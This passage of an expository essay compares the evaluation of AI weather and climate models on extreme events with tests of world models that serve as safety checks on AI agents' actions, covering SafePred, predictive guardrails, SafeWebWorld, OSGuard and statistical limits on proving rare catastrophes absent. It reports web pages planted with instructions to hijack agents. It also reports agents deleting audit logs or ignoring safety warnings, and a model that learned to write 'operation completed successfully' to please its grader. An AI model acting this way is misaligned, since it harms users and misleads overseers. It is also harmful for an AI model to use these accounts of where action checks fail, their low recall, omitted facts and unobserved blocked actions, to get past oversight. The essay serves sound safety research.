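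Zhang and colleagues knew about this problem, which statisticians call the forecaster's dilemma. They added a test using cases where both HRES and a version of GraphCast predicted a record, whether or not one occurred, and HRES still had smaller errors.

The selection effect also does not explain HRES's advantage. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* that HRES does well on records because it is a single physical simulation, which does not shrink towards the average. That cannot be the whole explanation. In the example, one run of a perfect physics-based model would be a second draw, *m* + *e*′, with an error unrelated to the real one. It too would average 1.5 when the outcome was 3. HRES must have had better information, predicted extremes too often, or been scored against a reference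 that favoured it.

*Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (2026) provides evidence for the second possibility. It reports that HRES predicts records much more often than learned models do, which helps HRES in tests limited to days when an extreme occurred. Scores that penalise false alarms more heavily generally favour the learned models. The paper finds that all the models contain similar amounts of information, and attributes most of the differences in ranking to poor calibration.

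*Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) applies the same statistical recalibration to every model before comparing them. After recalibration, GraphCast and FuXi give the most informative forecasts of extremes in most settings, even at record-level thresholds. But the method fits the recalibration to the same data it uses for scoring, so forecasters might not achieve the full gain in practice.

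### When the reference changes, so can the winner

Zhang and colleagues followed common practice in their main comparison. They measured the learned models against ERA5, which those models had trained on, and HRES against ECMWF's operational analysis, which comes from the same forecasting system as HRES. Van Velthoven and colleagues revisited the comparison for 2020 on a coarser grid and measured every model against the same reference, first ERA5 and then the analysis. The table shows typical errors (RMSE) two days ahead, for the same set of ERA5 records each time.

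| Records | Reference for the error | HRES | Three learned models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heat (°C) | ERA5 | 2.27 | 1.42–1.48 |
| Heat (°C) | Operational analysis | 0.87 | 1.40–1.49 |
| Cold (°C) | ERA5 | 2.51 | 1.91–2.26 |
| Cold (°C) | Operational analysis | 1.25 | 1.69–1.70 |
| Wind (m/s) | ERA5 | 1.35 | 1.50–1.60 |
| Wind (m/s) | Operational analysis | 1.16 | 1.43–1.53 |

For heat and cold, HRES moves from last to first when only the reference changes. The reversal for heat persists in cases where both HRES and a learned model had predicted a record. This weakens the extra test by Zhang and colleagues, because that test used the operational analysis. For wind, HRES ranks first under both references, so the original finding is better supported there.

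The two references also differ on which events were records. On the coarser grid, ERA5 had 7,754 heat records in 2020 and the analysis had 4,102 cases above the same thresholds, but only 2,548 were in both. If reference datasets can differ this much on whether a place had record heat, people who evaluate an action check should expect at least as much trouble deciding whether an action did harm.

### Ensembles on the far side of the record

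A fairer test is whether an ensemble gives a record a sensible probability, even if the ensemble's average stays below the record. Van Velthoven and colleagues tested four learned ensembles this way: ArchesWeatherGen, U-Cast, WeatherNext 2 and GenCast-mini, a reduced version of Google DeepMind's GenCast. They compared these with the IFS ensemble over land in 2022, at lead times of two, five, seven and ten days, using monthly records from 1979 to 2021. Their main score is a version of the CRPS that covers only the part of the forecast beyond the record. It includes every case, whether or not a record occurred, so false alarms count against a model.

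All four learned ensembles predicted record heat and cold better than the physics-based one at every lead time, when measured against ERA5. Two days ahead, their scores were 18–34% better for heat and 34–41% better for cold. By day ten, the gains had shrunk to 2–10% for heat and 9–17% for cold.

The researchers then raised the threshold to two local standard deviations beyond the old record, based on how much the monthly extreme varies from year to year. If learned models had a cap, they should have fallen behind. Instead, their advantage in two-day forecasts grew to 55–62% for heat and was 20–42% for cold. The only loss was a small one for U-Cast at ten days.

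The learned ensembles did less well on wind. At the record threshold two days ahead, three of them were 16–19% better than the IFS ensemble, but GenCast-mini was 29% worse. At the highest threshold ten days ahead, only ArchesWeatherGen was still better than the IFS ensemble, while U-Cast and WeatherNext 2 were each about 5% worse.

The large gains for extreme heat call for some caution because only 28 cases passed the highest threshold, and neighbouring cases may belong to the same heatwave. Much of the improvement came from days when no record was set. Two days ahead, the IFS ensemble predicted heat beyond the highest threshold about eight times as often as ERA5 showed it, so the learned ensembles gained by raising fewer false alarms. On the 28 cases, WeatherNext 2 scored 18% worse than the IFS ensemble on the ordinary CRPS. For extreme cold, however, WeatherNext 2 had roughly half the IFS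 ensemble's error on the main score in the cases that passed the highest threshold.

Evaluators of an action check would likewise need separate results for the actions that turned out to be harmful.

The second study on record heat has more reassuring results on misses. Wessel and colleagues tested WeatherNext 2 and the operational version of GenCast on heat in 2022, using a finer grid and the operational analysis as reference. Three days ahead, the learned ensembles' probabilities for records scored 24% and 21% better than those of the IFS ensemble. Depending on lead time, 39–45% of records were hotter than every member of the IFS ensemble, compared with 9–17% for WeatherNext 2 and 11–21% for GenCast. A standard statistical correction lowered the IFS figure to 9–16%, but the corrected ensemble still scored worse overall than the learned ones.

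Rankings depended on the reference here too. When Wessel and colleagues switched to ERA5, the learned ensembles lost much of their lead, and the IFS ensemble beat them on the probability of records at midnight UTC. The IFS ensemble's apparent bias also depended on the reference. It predicted record heat too rarely when compared with the analysis, but Van Velthoven and colleagues found that it predicted extreme heat far too often when compared with ERA5. The disagreement is striking, although the studies used different thresholds and grids.

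Measured against thermometer readings from 5,778 weather stations, both learned ensembles again gave better probabilities for record heat than the IFS ensemble, by 7–19%. Even so, about half of the station records were hotter than every member of the learned ensembles, compared with 62–63% for the IFS. Some of these misses probably reflect the difference between the temperature of a grid cell and that of a single station, but a user at the station would still have had no warning of the full heat.

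Both studies cover a single year, and neither tests rainfall. *On the Predictive Skill of Artificial Intelligence-based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (Almeida, Fernández-Torres and colleagues, 2026) found that learned models captured temperature extremes better than heavy rain. Forecasting a local record also does not show that a model can forecast an event unlike any in its training data, because a heatwave that is new to London may resemble an earlier one in Spain. The 2022 results show that learned ensembles can be useful beyond local records, but they do not overturn the result of the cyclone experiment, in which the training data held no comparable example from anywhere.

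For some users that may be enough. *Decision-oriented benchmarking to transform AI weather forecast access* (2026) describes a programme that texted monsoon forecasts to about 38 million Indian farmers in 2025. It used two models, AIFS and NeuralGCM, the second of which combines physical equations with learned parts. Unusually heavy rain reached southern India in late May, and then much of central India stayed dry for almost three weeks. Both models predicted the early rain and the dry spell, which could matter a great deal to a farmer deciding when to sow.

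### Climate: the same physics without the daily check

Climate projections involve the same atmosphere and physical laws as weather forecasts, but nobody can check a projection for 2080 against observations for decades. These projections estimate how the statistics of weather would change under conditions such as higher carbon dioxide. Beucler, Neelin and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Pathways from Weather to Climate*, note that observations of many such conditions do not exist yet, and that some conditions of interest will never occur.

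A learned weather model can forecast well for ten days and still produce an unrealistic climate. When researchers run these models for longer, many drift away from realistic conditions or become unstable after several months. Short-range error, the usual training score, is also a poor guide to climate accuracy. While training ACE2, a learned climate model, its developers ran five-year simulations at each stage and found that the version with the lowest short-range error did not necessarily have the most accurate climate.

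In a shared test called AIMIP, learned models simulated the atmosphere from 1979 to 2024 using observed sea-surface temperatures. Several reproduced the main features of the period, including the atmosphere's response to El Niño. Some warmed too little and seemed to drift back towards the average climate of their training data. When the organisers made the sea uniformly warmer, beyond the conditions in the training data, the models' responses diverged.

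In climate science, carbon dioxide is a forcing, an outside influence on the climate. It is like an action in a world model, because people can change it and want to know what would follow. There is only one historical record to learn from, and in it carbon dioxide, sea temperature and other influences changed together. A model trained on this record can predict well and still get their separate effects wrong.

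Beucler and colleagues describe two tests that exposed this confusion in versions of ACE2. Both versions were trained to imitate SHiELD, a physics-based model, so the researchers could run SHiELD under the same conditions and compare the results. In the first test, sea temperatures rose as they had in reality while carbon dioxide stayed at its 1979 level. The learned model warmed much too little. It had been trained only on simulations of the historical period, in which the sea never warmed without a rise in carbon dioxide.

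The second version was trained on settled climates with one, two and four times today's carbon dioxide. It reproduced a climate with three times today's level well, including its extreme rainfall. When the researchers suddenly quadrupled carbon dioxide, the learned atmosphere reached the temperature of a fully adjusted climate within about 90 days. The ocean needs much longer to warm, so this violated conservation of energy. In the training data, four times the carbon dioxide had always come with an ocean that had finished warming.

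The developers fixed much of this by adding simulations in which carbon dioxide varied at random while sea temperatures gradually changed. The new version separated the two effects better, including in both tests that its predecessors had failed. It also needed about 25% fewer training samples than either predecessor, so the variety of the samples seems to have mattered more than their number.

Beucler and colleagues propose two minimum requirements for AI in climate modelling. Forcings must be explicit in the model so that a user can change each one independently, and developers must test the model outside its training conditions, including on extremes and on situations that never happened. Both requirements would also make sense for a world model, with actions in place of forcings. The ACE2 failures suggest that a world model could be accurate on everything in its records and still be wrong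 about the effects of an action that people had always taken together with something else.

Passing such tests is weaker evidence than a weather model's daily record. *WIND* (Aich, Fürst and colleagues, 2026), for instance, can steer a learned model of the atmosphere into a warmer world by fixing global averages, but no observations from that world exist to compare with the result. ACE2 can be compared with SHiELD, but SHiELD is a physics-based model, and such models cannot be checked against unobserved climates either. They also disagree about how much warming a doubling of carbon dioxide would cause. If SHiELD's response to carbon dioxide is wrong, a perfect imitation of it will be wrong by the same amount.

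## How well do today's world models foresee the results of AI actions?

Researchers can test a world model of software much more directly than a climate model, by carrying out an action in a real system and comparing the result with the prediction. Many of these tests use large language models, because AI agents do much of their work on computers through text, typing commands and receiving written replies.

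### Predicting the computer's reply

*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), by the Qwen Team at the Chinese company Alibaba, introduced a language model that imitates seven kinds of computer environment. The model receives a description of the environment, the interaction so far and the agent's next action, and it predicts the real environment's reply. The reply might be an error message, a page of search results or a text description of a phone's next screen. The team trained the model on more than 10 million recorded interactions.

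For the test, AI agents worked through tasks from nine existing benchmarks in real environments, which produced 2,170 real replies for the models to predict. Another language model, GPT-5.2, compared each prediction with the real reply and graded its format, factual accuracy, consistency, realism and completeness. The table shows the highest average grade, from 0 to 100, that any of the 16 tested models achieved in each environment.

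| Environment | Highest grade | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Desktop computer | 70.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
| Calls to software tools | 70.1 | GPT-5.4 |
| Software engineering | 68.5 | Qwen-AgentWorld |
| Android phone | 61.7 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
| Command line | 59.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
| Web pages | 54.7 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
| Web search | 37.8 | Qwen-AgentWorld |

These grades show where prediction is hardest, though they are not percentages of correct predictions. To predict search results, a model has to know what is currently on the web, which changes constantly. All three language models used as graders also scored factual accuracy lower than the other four qualities.

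The grading deliberately allows some errors. No simulator can predict which process number a computer will assign, so any number in the right format counts as correct. Software and files that were on the machine before the agent started need only look plausible. This leniency is reasonable for a training simulator but a problem for an action check. In the earlier server log example, the deciding fact was that an auditor's program already used the logs, and a prediction could score well without including that fact.

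During training, the model also learned to write phrases such as "operation completed successfully" into its predictions, because the language model grading it rewarded them. The team reduced this with stricter grading and some exact, automatic tests. An action check with the same bias would tend to approve harmful actions.

Despite its low grade on search, Qwen-AgentWorld was useful for training search agents. An agent that practised on the model's invented search results later scored 50.3% on search tasks, while one that practised with a live search engine scored 45.6%. This fits Parker's view that a model's adequacy depends on its purpose. Search results used for practice can be fictional as long as they are realistic, but checking an action requires information that is true.

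The strongest models of late 2026 came out after this test and might do better, but newer models did not always score higher. Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 56.6 over the seven environments, slightly below the older Opus 4.6 at 57.8. Training specifically as a world model made a bigger difference, raising the smaller of two Qwen models from 47.7 to 56.4.

### Fixed rules and open settings

In *From Word to World*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared environments that follow fixed rules with more open ones. They trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-7B, on tens of thousands of recorded interactions from each environment and counted a prediction as correct only if it matched the real reply exactly.

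They also tested whether plans made inside the world model work outside it. An agent first attempts a task in the world model, and the researchers then replay its actions in the real environment. The consistency ratio is the success rate of these replays divided by the agent's success rate when it works directly in the real environment. A ratio of 1 means that the replays succeed as often as the agent does when it works there directly.

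| Environment | Exact predictions | Consistency ratio |
|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household text game) | 99.9% | 0.96 |
| SciWorld (science experiments in text) | 98.6% | 0.91 |
| TextWorld (text adventure) | 70.6% | 0.92 |
| WebShop (simulated online shop) | 79.1% | 0.67 |
| StableToolBench (replies from online tools) | 48.9% | Not tested |

The figure for TextWorld is a lower bound, because the game can describe the same situation in several ways. In WebShop, agents succeeded in 30% of tasks when they worked directly, but in only 20% when they replayed plans from the world model. Errors add up over a long plan, as in the bound from Dalrymple and colleagues. If ten predictions in a row are independent, the chance that all of them are right is about 99% when each is 99.9% accurate, but only 9% when each is 79% accurate. Plans succeed more often than these figures imply, because many errors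 don't affect the task.

The main difficulty in WebShop was predicting search results. When the researchers started the simulation from real search results, the consistency ratio for one agent, GPT-4o, rose from 0.56 to nearly 1. More training data also helped in the open settings. Accuracy on StableToolBench was still improving at 160,000 examples, whereas accuracy in the three text games levelled off after about 20,000 recorded runs. Since WebShop is itself a simulation, much smaller and more stable than the real web, these results probably overstate how well the models would predict real websites.

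Open environments also make predictions harder to score. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) note in their survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* that when the state is a text, there is rarely a single correct next state. Meteorologists can subtract a measured temperature from a predicted one, but people evaluating a text prediction have to decide which differences matter.

In the WebShop experiments, agents used a world model to check purchases before checkout, since they could not undo them. If the model predicted that a purchase would not complete the task correctly, the agent kept shopping. This improved the success rate of all seven agents. GPT-4o's rose from 29% to 35% with up to ten checks. More checks did not always help. GPT-4-turbo's rate rose from 18% to 33% with up to two checks, but only to 26% with up to fifty. The check was for unsuccessful purchases rather than harm, so these results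 provide little evidence of how well it would recognise danger.

Ko, Wang and colleagues (2026) built *MLE-World* to predict what a machine-learning program will print when it runs, including its error messages and final score. Its predictions matched the real output for 77.9% of 1,700 new programs, compared with 41.1% for the best of two much larger models without special training. The new programs addressed the same 17 tasks as the training programs, so the test shows little about the model's accuracy on unfamiliar tasks.

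MLE-World also estimates its confidence in each prediction from the probability it assigns to the most likely outcome, whether that is a type of error or no error. Its predictions were more accurate when this confidence was higher. The system therefore runs a program for real when confidence falls below a threshold. It also runs any program with the best predicted score so far. A wrong prediction mostly wastes computing time. An action check could similarly send uncertain cases to a person, but it could not safely carry out an irreversible action to find out whether it was harmful.

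### Do predictions make agents safer?

Chen, Liao and colleagues (2026) report large safety gains from *SafePred*, an action check meant to catch delayed harm. In one of their examples, an agent upgrades a computer's main copy of the programming language Python to make a project run. The project works, but the upgrade breaks other services that needed the old version. In another example, which closely resembles the server case, an agent cleans up logs, and auditors later cannot trace what happened.

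SafePred uses a language model to predict an action's immediate result and its longer-term effect on the task, and to compare both with a list of safety policies. If the model predicts a violation, SafePred blocks the action and explains why, and the agent then revises its action and its overall plan. The main tests used GPT-4o, from 2024, as the agent and Qwen3-Max as the predictor.

On OS-Harm, a set of computer tasks with safety risks, the share of tasks that the agent completed or abandoned without violating a policy rose from 87% to 99%. On WASP, where web pages contain planted instructions meant to hijack the agent, that share rose from 55% to 98%. The agent also finished more tasks, rising from 22% to 35% on OS-Harm and from 63% to 98% on WASP.

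Prediction was only part of the reason. Adding general safety instructions to the agent's prompt raised compliance on OS-Harm to 95%, although the agent then finished fewer tasks. When Chen and colleagues tested how well several checks labeled individual steps as safe or unsafe, SafePred was right 90.6% of the time and HarmonyGuard, which does not predict consequences, was right 89.5% of the time. The long-term forecast mattered on tasks with delayed risks, where compliance without it was 93%, the same as with no check. Compliance was also 93% when the agent could not revise its plan, so the forecast seems to have helped only when it could influence later actions.

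*Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examined such checks in more detail in two test environments. HarnessAudit contains digital tasks with rules about which tools, files and information an agent may use. IS-Bench contains simulated household tasks, such as cleaning a fan, which the agent should switch off first.

One experiment tested the predictions alone. Seven language models predicted from recorded runs whether the current action, or a specific later one, would break a safety rule. The forecasts covered up to six actions in HarnessAudit and three in IS-Bench, counting the current action. Several models had fairly high accuracy but low recall, which is possible because most actions are safe. Suppose 50 of 1,000 actions are harmful, and a check catches 20 of them and raises 10 false alarms. It classifies 960 actions correctly,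 so its accuracy is 96%, but its recall, the share of harmful actions it catches, is only 40%.

Several models' recall dropped sharply when they forecast beyond the current action, even when accuracy hardly changed. The decline was not always steady, and Qwen-AgentWorld, which was trained specifically as a world model, kept comparatively stable recall. Forecasting further ahead was also harder than predicting an action's consequences, because the model had to guess what the agent would do next. Predictions were weakest in IS-Bench when the models received only general safety advice, or rules extracted from other examples, instead of the full rules for the task. That is a concern for open environments, where nobody can write down every relevant rule.

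In a separate experiment, Zhao and colleagues gave predictions to four working agents. In one arrangement, the agent could request a prediction and could ignore it. In another, a compulsory check blocked actions that it predicted would be unsafe. The same language model served as both agent and predictor in the main tests. The table compares runs without predictions with those under the compulsory check. The digital scores run from 0 to 100.

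| Agent | Digital safety score | Digital completion score | Household tasks completed safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 → 85.1 | 83.6 → 82.4 | 23.0% → 22.4% |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 → 72.2 | 88.1 → 88.2 | 20.4% → 33.0% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 → 74.5 | 85.7 → 77.3 | 28.3% → 21.2% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 → 78.3 | 89.8 → 85.2 | 27.5% → 26.0% |

The compulsory check made all four agents safer on digital tasks, by about 3 to 10 points, a better result than the paper's title suggests. On household tasks, only Gemini improved. With the check, agents used an average of 850,000 tokens (the units of text a language model reads and writes) per digital task, about 6.3 times as many as without predictions. On household tasks, they used about 3.2 times as many.

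Predictions helped less when they were optional. The digital safety score fell for two agents and rose for two. Agents asked for a prediction in 25–47% of digital runs and in at most 16% of household runs. In the digital tasks, they usually changed their next action after receiving one, but they replaced an unsafe action with a safe one in at most 20% of the recorded cases.

To find out what made the compulsory check work, Zhao and colleagues altered its feedback to one agent, Qwen3.5-27B, on digital tasks. They replaced the explanations with irrelevant text but kept the predicted judgement of whether an action was risky. The safety score rose by 3.5 points and the completion score fell by 10.5. They conclude that the agent was not using the content of the predictions faithfully. Much of the protection may have come from blocking actions. When they reversed the judgements as well, safety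 reached 90.1 and completion fell to 13.7, presumably because the agent could do very little and so broke few rules.

They also replaced the predictions with real results by trying each action in a separate copy of the environment. The safety score was 84.7, almost the same as the 85.1 with predictions. More accurate forecasts of single actions would therefore probably not have made this agent much safer, because it still broke rules later in the task.

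The difference from SafePred's results may come from the choice of agents, predictors and tasks. Within the SafePred study alone, compliance on OS-Harm ranged from 92% to 99% depending on which language model made the predictions. Neither study included the strongest models of late 2026, so a better predictor might improve on both. The experiment with real results suggests that agents would also need to respond better to warnings.

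### Leaving out the deciding fact

A prediction can be correct but useless for deciding whether to allow an action. *Beyond Plausible Prediction* (Hu, Cristea and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent about to install a software update from an unverified source. A world model predicts that the update will install successfully, which is probably true but omits the reason to block the installation.

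Compare this with installing an update from the official source. If *x*₁ and *x*₂ are the two situations, *f* is the prediction and *d* is the right decision, then

*f*(*x*₁) = *f*(*x*₂), but *d*(*x*₁) ≠ *d*(*x*₂)

A check based only on the prediction must treat both updates the same way, so it will be wrong about one of them. Predicting the next screen more accurately will not help, because the prediction is already right in both cases. Training a model to predict the next screen can encourage it to omit an update's source, because the training does little to reward including the source when the next screen does not show it.

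Hu and colleagues call a prediction safety-sufficient if it preserves the facts that someone needs to decide whether to go ahead with an action. They built a benchmark, SafeWebWorld, to test for this. Ten open models each made predictions for 300 web actions. Human judges found 86.1% of the 3,000 predictions plausible, though they did not compare them with what happened on a real website. In the 240 cases where it would have been unsafe to go ahead, the models' predictions included only 23–38% of the facts needed for the decision.

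In a separate test of 3,000 cases, models had to decide whether to carry out an action, ask the user for clarification or block it. WebSynthesis-Qwen3-8B, a model trained to simulate websites, allowed only two of 2,400 unsafe actions (0.08%). It blocked 99.9% of the actions it should have blocked. When it should have asked for clarification, it never did, and almost always blocked the action instead. Judging by its average score, it still allowed nearly all the safe actions. Such a check would prevent most harm, but it would also stop a payment that the user could have approved if asked.

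The commercial models in a smaller test of 300 cases made more dangerous errors. GPT-5.6 allowed 11% of unsafe actions, Claude Opus 4.8 allowed 13% and Gemini 2.5 Pro allowed 4%. The models ran with different settings, so these figures do not rank them fairly. All three companies had released newer models by December 2026.

Hu and colleagues trained two small models to report the deciding facts. The models then reported about 90% of them, but their decisions did not improve to match. After training, the Llama model recognised only 0.5% of the cases that called for a question, down from 74%.

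The researchers recovered much of the lost ability by combining the two trained models' scores for the three decisions. The combined system allowed no unsafe actions in the 3,000-case test and averaged 96% accuracy over the three kinds of decision. They also tested it on 30 sets of three closely matched cases, where the right decisions were to allow one action, ask a question about another and block the third. It got all three right in only 9% of the sets, compared with 73% for the original Llama model. Its high average accuracy hid this failure on important cases, as GraphCast's did for extreme rain.

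### Ranking robots in simulation

For robots, world models usually predict video. A robot's policy is the program that turns camera images and instructions into movements. In a learned simulator, the world model generates the next images in response to each movement, and the policy reacts to them as if they were real. Quevedo, Liang and Yang (2025) tested policies this way in *Evaluating Robot Policies in a World Model*, using a system now called WorldGym. A second AI model watched the generated videos and judged whether the robot had succeeded. WorldGym preserved the ranking of the policies. It imitated the robot arm's movements well, but had difficulty generating realistic contact with objects.

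*WorldEval* (2025) reports a similar result from more than 1,000 real trials: policies that did well in its simulator also tended to do well on real robots. *GigaWorld-1* (2026) makes this agreement its main measure of a simulator's quality:

ρ = Corr( *S*_real(π), *S*_wm(π) )

Here *S*_real(π) is how often policy π succeeds in reality, and *S*_wm(π) is how often it succeeds in the world model. Corr is the correlation between the two across a set of policies.

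The correlation between simulated and real success rates can be perfect even when every simulated rate is wrong. Suppose three policies succeed in 20%, 40% and 60% of real trials, and in 50%, 70% and 90% of simulated ones. The correlation is 1, so a company could use the simulator to choose the best policy, but not to decide whether that policy is safe enough to run near people, because it fails in 40% of real trials and only 10% of simulated ones.

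*Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) compared three policies on three simple tasks, such as putting a banana in a box, with five real trials and eleven simulated ones for each pairing of policy and task. Both world models in the comparison tended to make the tasks easier than they were in reality. The samples are small, but for an action check, overestimating success is more dangerous than underestimating it.

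A simulator can also rank familiar policies correctly but fail on a new one. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) warns that this may happen when a policy reaches situations the simulator has not covered. More generally, Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) argue in *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* that a plausible video does not show that a model responds correctly to actions or helps a robot make better decisions.

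The automatic judge can add its own errors. *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (2026) used WorldGym's tasks to compare five world models, and tested its judge on 48 videos of real robots, 24 of which showed failures. The judge scored six of the 24 failures as successes and made no other mistakes. Because the videos were real, none of these errors came from a world model's predictions.

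## Can predictions about AI actions be checked every day?

AI agents ought to be easier to study than the weather in one respect, because they act millions of times a day and a computer usually responds to an action within seconds. Forecasters wait six hours to check the first step of an AIFS forecast. Suppose a world model predicts that deleting a company's old server logs will free 38 gigabytes, that no program will report an error in the next hour, and that the nightly backup has a 2% chance of failing. The company can check the first prediction at once, the second within the hour and the third the next morning.

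For probabilities like the 2%, a common measure is the Brier score, a proper score that averages the squared difference between each stated probability *p*ᵢ and the outcome *o*ᵢ, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

Brier score = (1/*N*) Σ (*p*ᵢ − *o*ᵢ)²

A lower score is better. The forecast of a 2% chance that the backup fails scores 0.0004 if the backup works and 0.96 if it fails. A company whose agents take a million actions a day could score that many such predictions daily. ECMWF's learned ensemble takes more than eleven years to produce a million predictions, if each global map counts as one.

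A company can check predictions about immediate results every day. But an action check also needs predictions about harm, which are much harder to compare with what happened.

### Blocked actions leave no outcome

When a check blocks an action to prevent harm, nobody sees what the action would have done. Weather forecasters see what happens whether or not they predicted a storm, because a forecast does not change the weather. In *OSGuard* (2026), a benchmark for the safety of agents that operate computers, a language model reviews each proposed action and either allows it or blocks it as unsafe or unrelated to the task. After a block, the agent receives a short explanation and proposes something else, and the computer never carries out the original action.

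Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) illustrates it with bail. A court learns whether a defendant would fail to return only if the judge releases that defendant, and judges don't choose whom to release at random. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) describes the same difficulty at a company that made small loans. D'Amour could look up whether borrowers had repaid loans that an AI system would have refused, but there were no repayment records for applicants whom the system would have approved and the loan officers had turned down.

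Suppose agents propose 10,000 actions. A check blocks 500 and allows 9,500, of which 19 cause harm. If *h* is the unknown number of harmful actions among the 500, then

recall = *h* / (*h* + 19)

If none of the blocked actions would have caused harm, recall is 0%. If all 500 would have, it is 500/519, or 96%. The company can't tell from its records whether the check catches almost every harmful action or none of them.

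Suppose the company picks 50 of the blocked actions at random and runs them in a test copy that behaves exactly like the real system. Ten of them, or 20%, cause harm, so the best estimate of *h* is 100 and the estimated recall is 100/119, or about 84%. With only 50 tests, the true share of harmful actions could plausibly be anywhere from 10% to 34%, which would put recall between about 72% and 90%. By the same estimate, around 400 of the 500 blocks were unnecessary.

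A company can compare two checks without knowing the recall of either. D'Amour explains a method that Ben-Michael and colleagues developed for randomised trials of human decisions made with and without AI advice. To apply it to action checks, a company could randomly assign 10,000 proposed actions to each check. Random assignment would give both checks about the same number of harmful proposals. If one check blocks 500 actions and lets 19 harmful ones through, while the other blocks 700 and lets 9 harmful ones through, then the stricter check has caught about ten more harmful actions, apart from differences due to chance. It has also blocked 200 more actions, so about 190 of those are extra false alarms. Managers can then decide whether preventing ten harms is worth 190 more interruptions.

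This method assumes that a decision about one case does not affect the others. That assumption fails in a system like OSGuard's, where blocking an action changes what the agent proposes next, so the company should assign whole tasks, rather than single actions, to each check.

Missing outcomes can also distort a check that learns from experience. In *Does Scaling Toward AGI Depend on What System-1 Lets System-2 Execute?*, Wang, Qu and colleagues (2026) discuss a similar problem in a system that saves computing power by using a small model to select which actions a larger model should work on. If the small model wrongly gives a useful kind of action a low score, the system may never run that kind of action, so the score may never be corrected. An action check that learned only from the actions it allowed could discover some of its misses, but none of its false alarms.

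### Harm that comes late or has no clear cause

The 84% estimate depends on the company having noticed every harm that the allowed actions caused. If an agent deleted the server logs in February, nobody would notice until the audit the following January. If another 31 of the 9,500 allowed actions turn out within a year to have caused harm, the estimated recall falls to 100/150, or 67%. Tests in the copy may also miss slow harms, which would make the estimate too low, so the company may not know whether 84% is too high or too low.

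The company could review each action after an hour, a month and a year. If 19 of last year's 50 harms had appeared within a month, and this year's one-month review also found 19, the company could estimate a final total of about 50. That estimate assumes that this year's harms appear at the same pace.

Some harms are never traced to an action. A payroll program might fail three weeks after an agent updated shared software, by which time two engineers and another agent have also changed the same server. A thermometer reading is enough to check a temperature forecast, whatever caused the temperature, but checking a prediction about an action's effects requires knowing what the action caused. The rule that Bengio and colleagues proposed compares acting with abstaining, and nobody can observe the result of the option the system didn't take, so even an allowed action tests only half of the comparison.

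### A clean record and rare catastrophes

Suppose each of *n* independent actions has the same probability *p* of causing a catastrophe. The probability that none of them does is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. After a record with no catastrophes, the usual 95% upper bound on *p* is the value that would have made such a record only 5% likely:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

*n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is approximately −*p*, which gives

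*p* ≈ 3/*n*

Under the statistical rule of three, a company needs about three million trials without a catastrophe to show that catastrophes happen in fewer than one in a million actions.

Agents that take a million actions a day would complete those trials in three days. But at that rate, a probability of one in a million still means one catastrophe a day on average. Suppose the company wants to show that it should expect fewer than one catastrophe per decade. Its agents take 3.65 billion actions in a decade, so it needs about 11 billion trials, or 30 years of operation, without a catastrophe. Doubling the number of agents would not shorten the 30 years, because they would gather evidence twice as fast but also create twice as many opportunities for a catastrophe.

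Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, make a similar point with a Bayesian calculation. An observer who begins with almost no knowledge of a program's failure rate, and sees it run for a time *t*₀ without failing, should estimate the chance that it will run for a further time *t* without failing as

*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*)

After one year without a failure, the chance of another such year is 50%, and the chance of ten more is 9%. Strong evidence from elsewhere could justify more confidence, but little of that confidence would come from the test.

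Finding and fixing faults improves reliability more and more slowly, because the most frequent faults tend to appear first. In one command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini examined, total testing time rose almost twelvefold between the 40th and the 130th failure, while the estimated average time to the next failure less than quadrupled. A repair can also introduce a new fault, and the only way to rule that out by testing is another long run without failures. Strictly, a company that updates its agent or its check every month has to restart its count of failure-free time after each update.

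In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA researchers Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to test a system that may fail at most once in a billion ten-hour missions. With ten copies running continuously, testers should expect to wait about 114,000 years for the first failure, or 114 years with 10,000 copies.

Butler and Finelli also identified an exception for programs that receive few inputs in use and that testers can run quickly. If a program handled one input a month and each test took a tenth of a second, testing would take 16 days. By the same reasoning, a check that reviews a few large payments a month should be much easier to test than one that reviews every click. But Butler and Finelli warn that testers also need time to decide whether each answer is correct. Deciding whether a payment did harm could take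 much longer than a tenth of a second.

Computers have since become much cheaper and faster, and in their retrospective *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini accepted that simulation had made far larger tests feasible. The main doubt is then whether the simulation and the program that judges the results can be trusted. They also explained that the limit on what testing can establish depends on the system and the evidence available, contrary to the common belief that they had set a fixed numerical limit.

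The three million trials must also be representative of real use and independent of one another. An agent that searches for a check's weaknesses will produce cases unlike those in an ordinary test. Independence is a problem in meteorology too. A global grid with quarter-degree spacing has more than a million points, but one misplaced storm causes errors at many neighbouring points, so a single forecast provides far fewer than a million independent tests. Partly because evaluation periods are short, Bröcker and colleagues recommend techniques such as bootstrapping, which resamples the record many times to show how much a score depends on the particular cases included.

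Thousands of copies of an agent making the same mistake on the same kind of task would be the equivalent of a misplaced storm. If three million actions consist of 3,000 different cases, each repeated a thousand times with the same result, they count as only 3,000 independent trials. The upper bound on the error rate is then one in a thousand, not one in a million.

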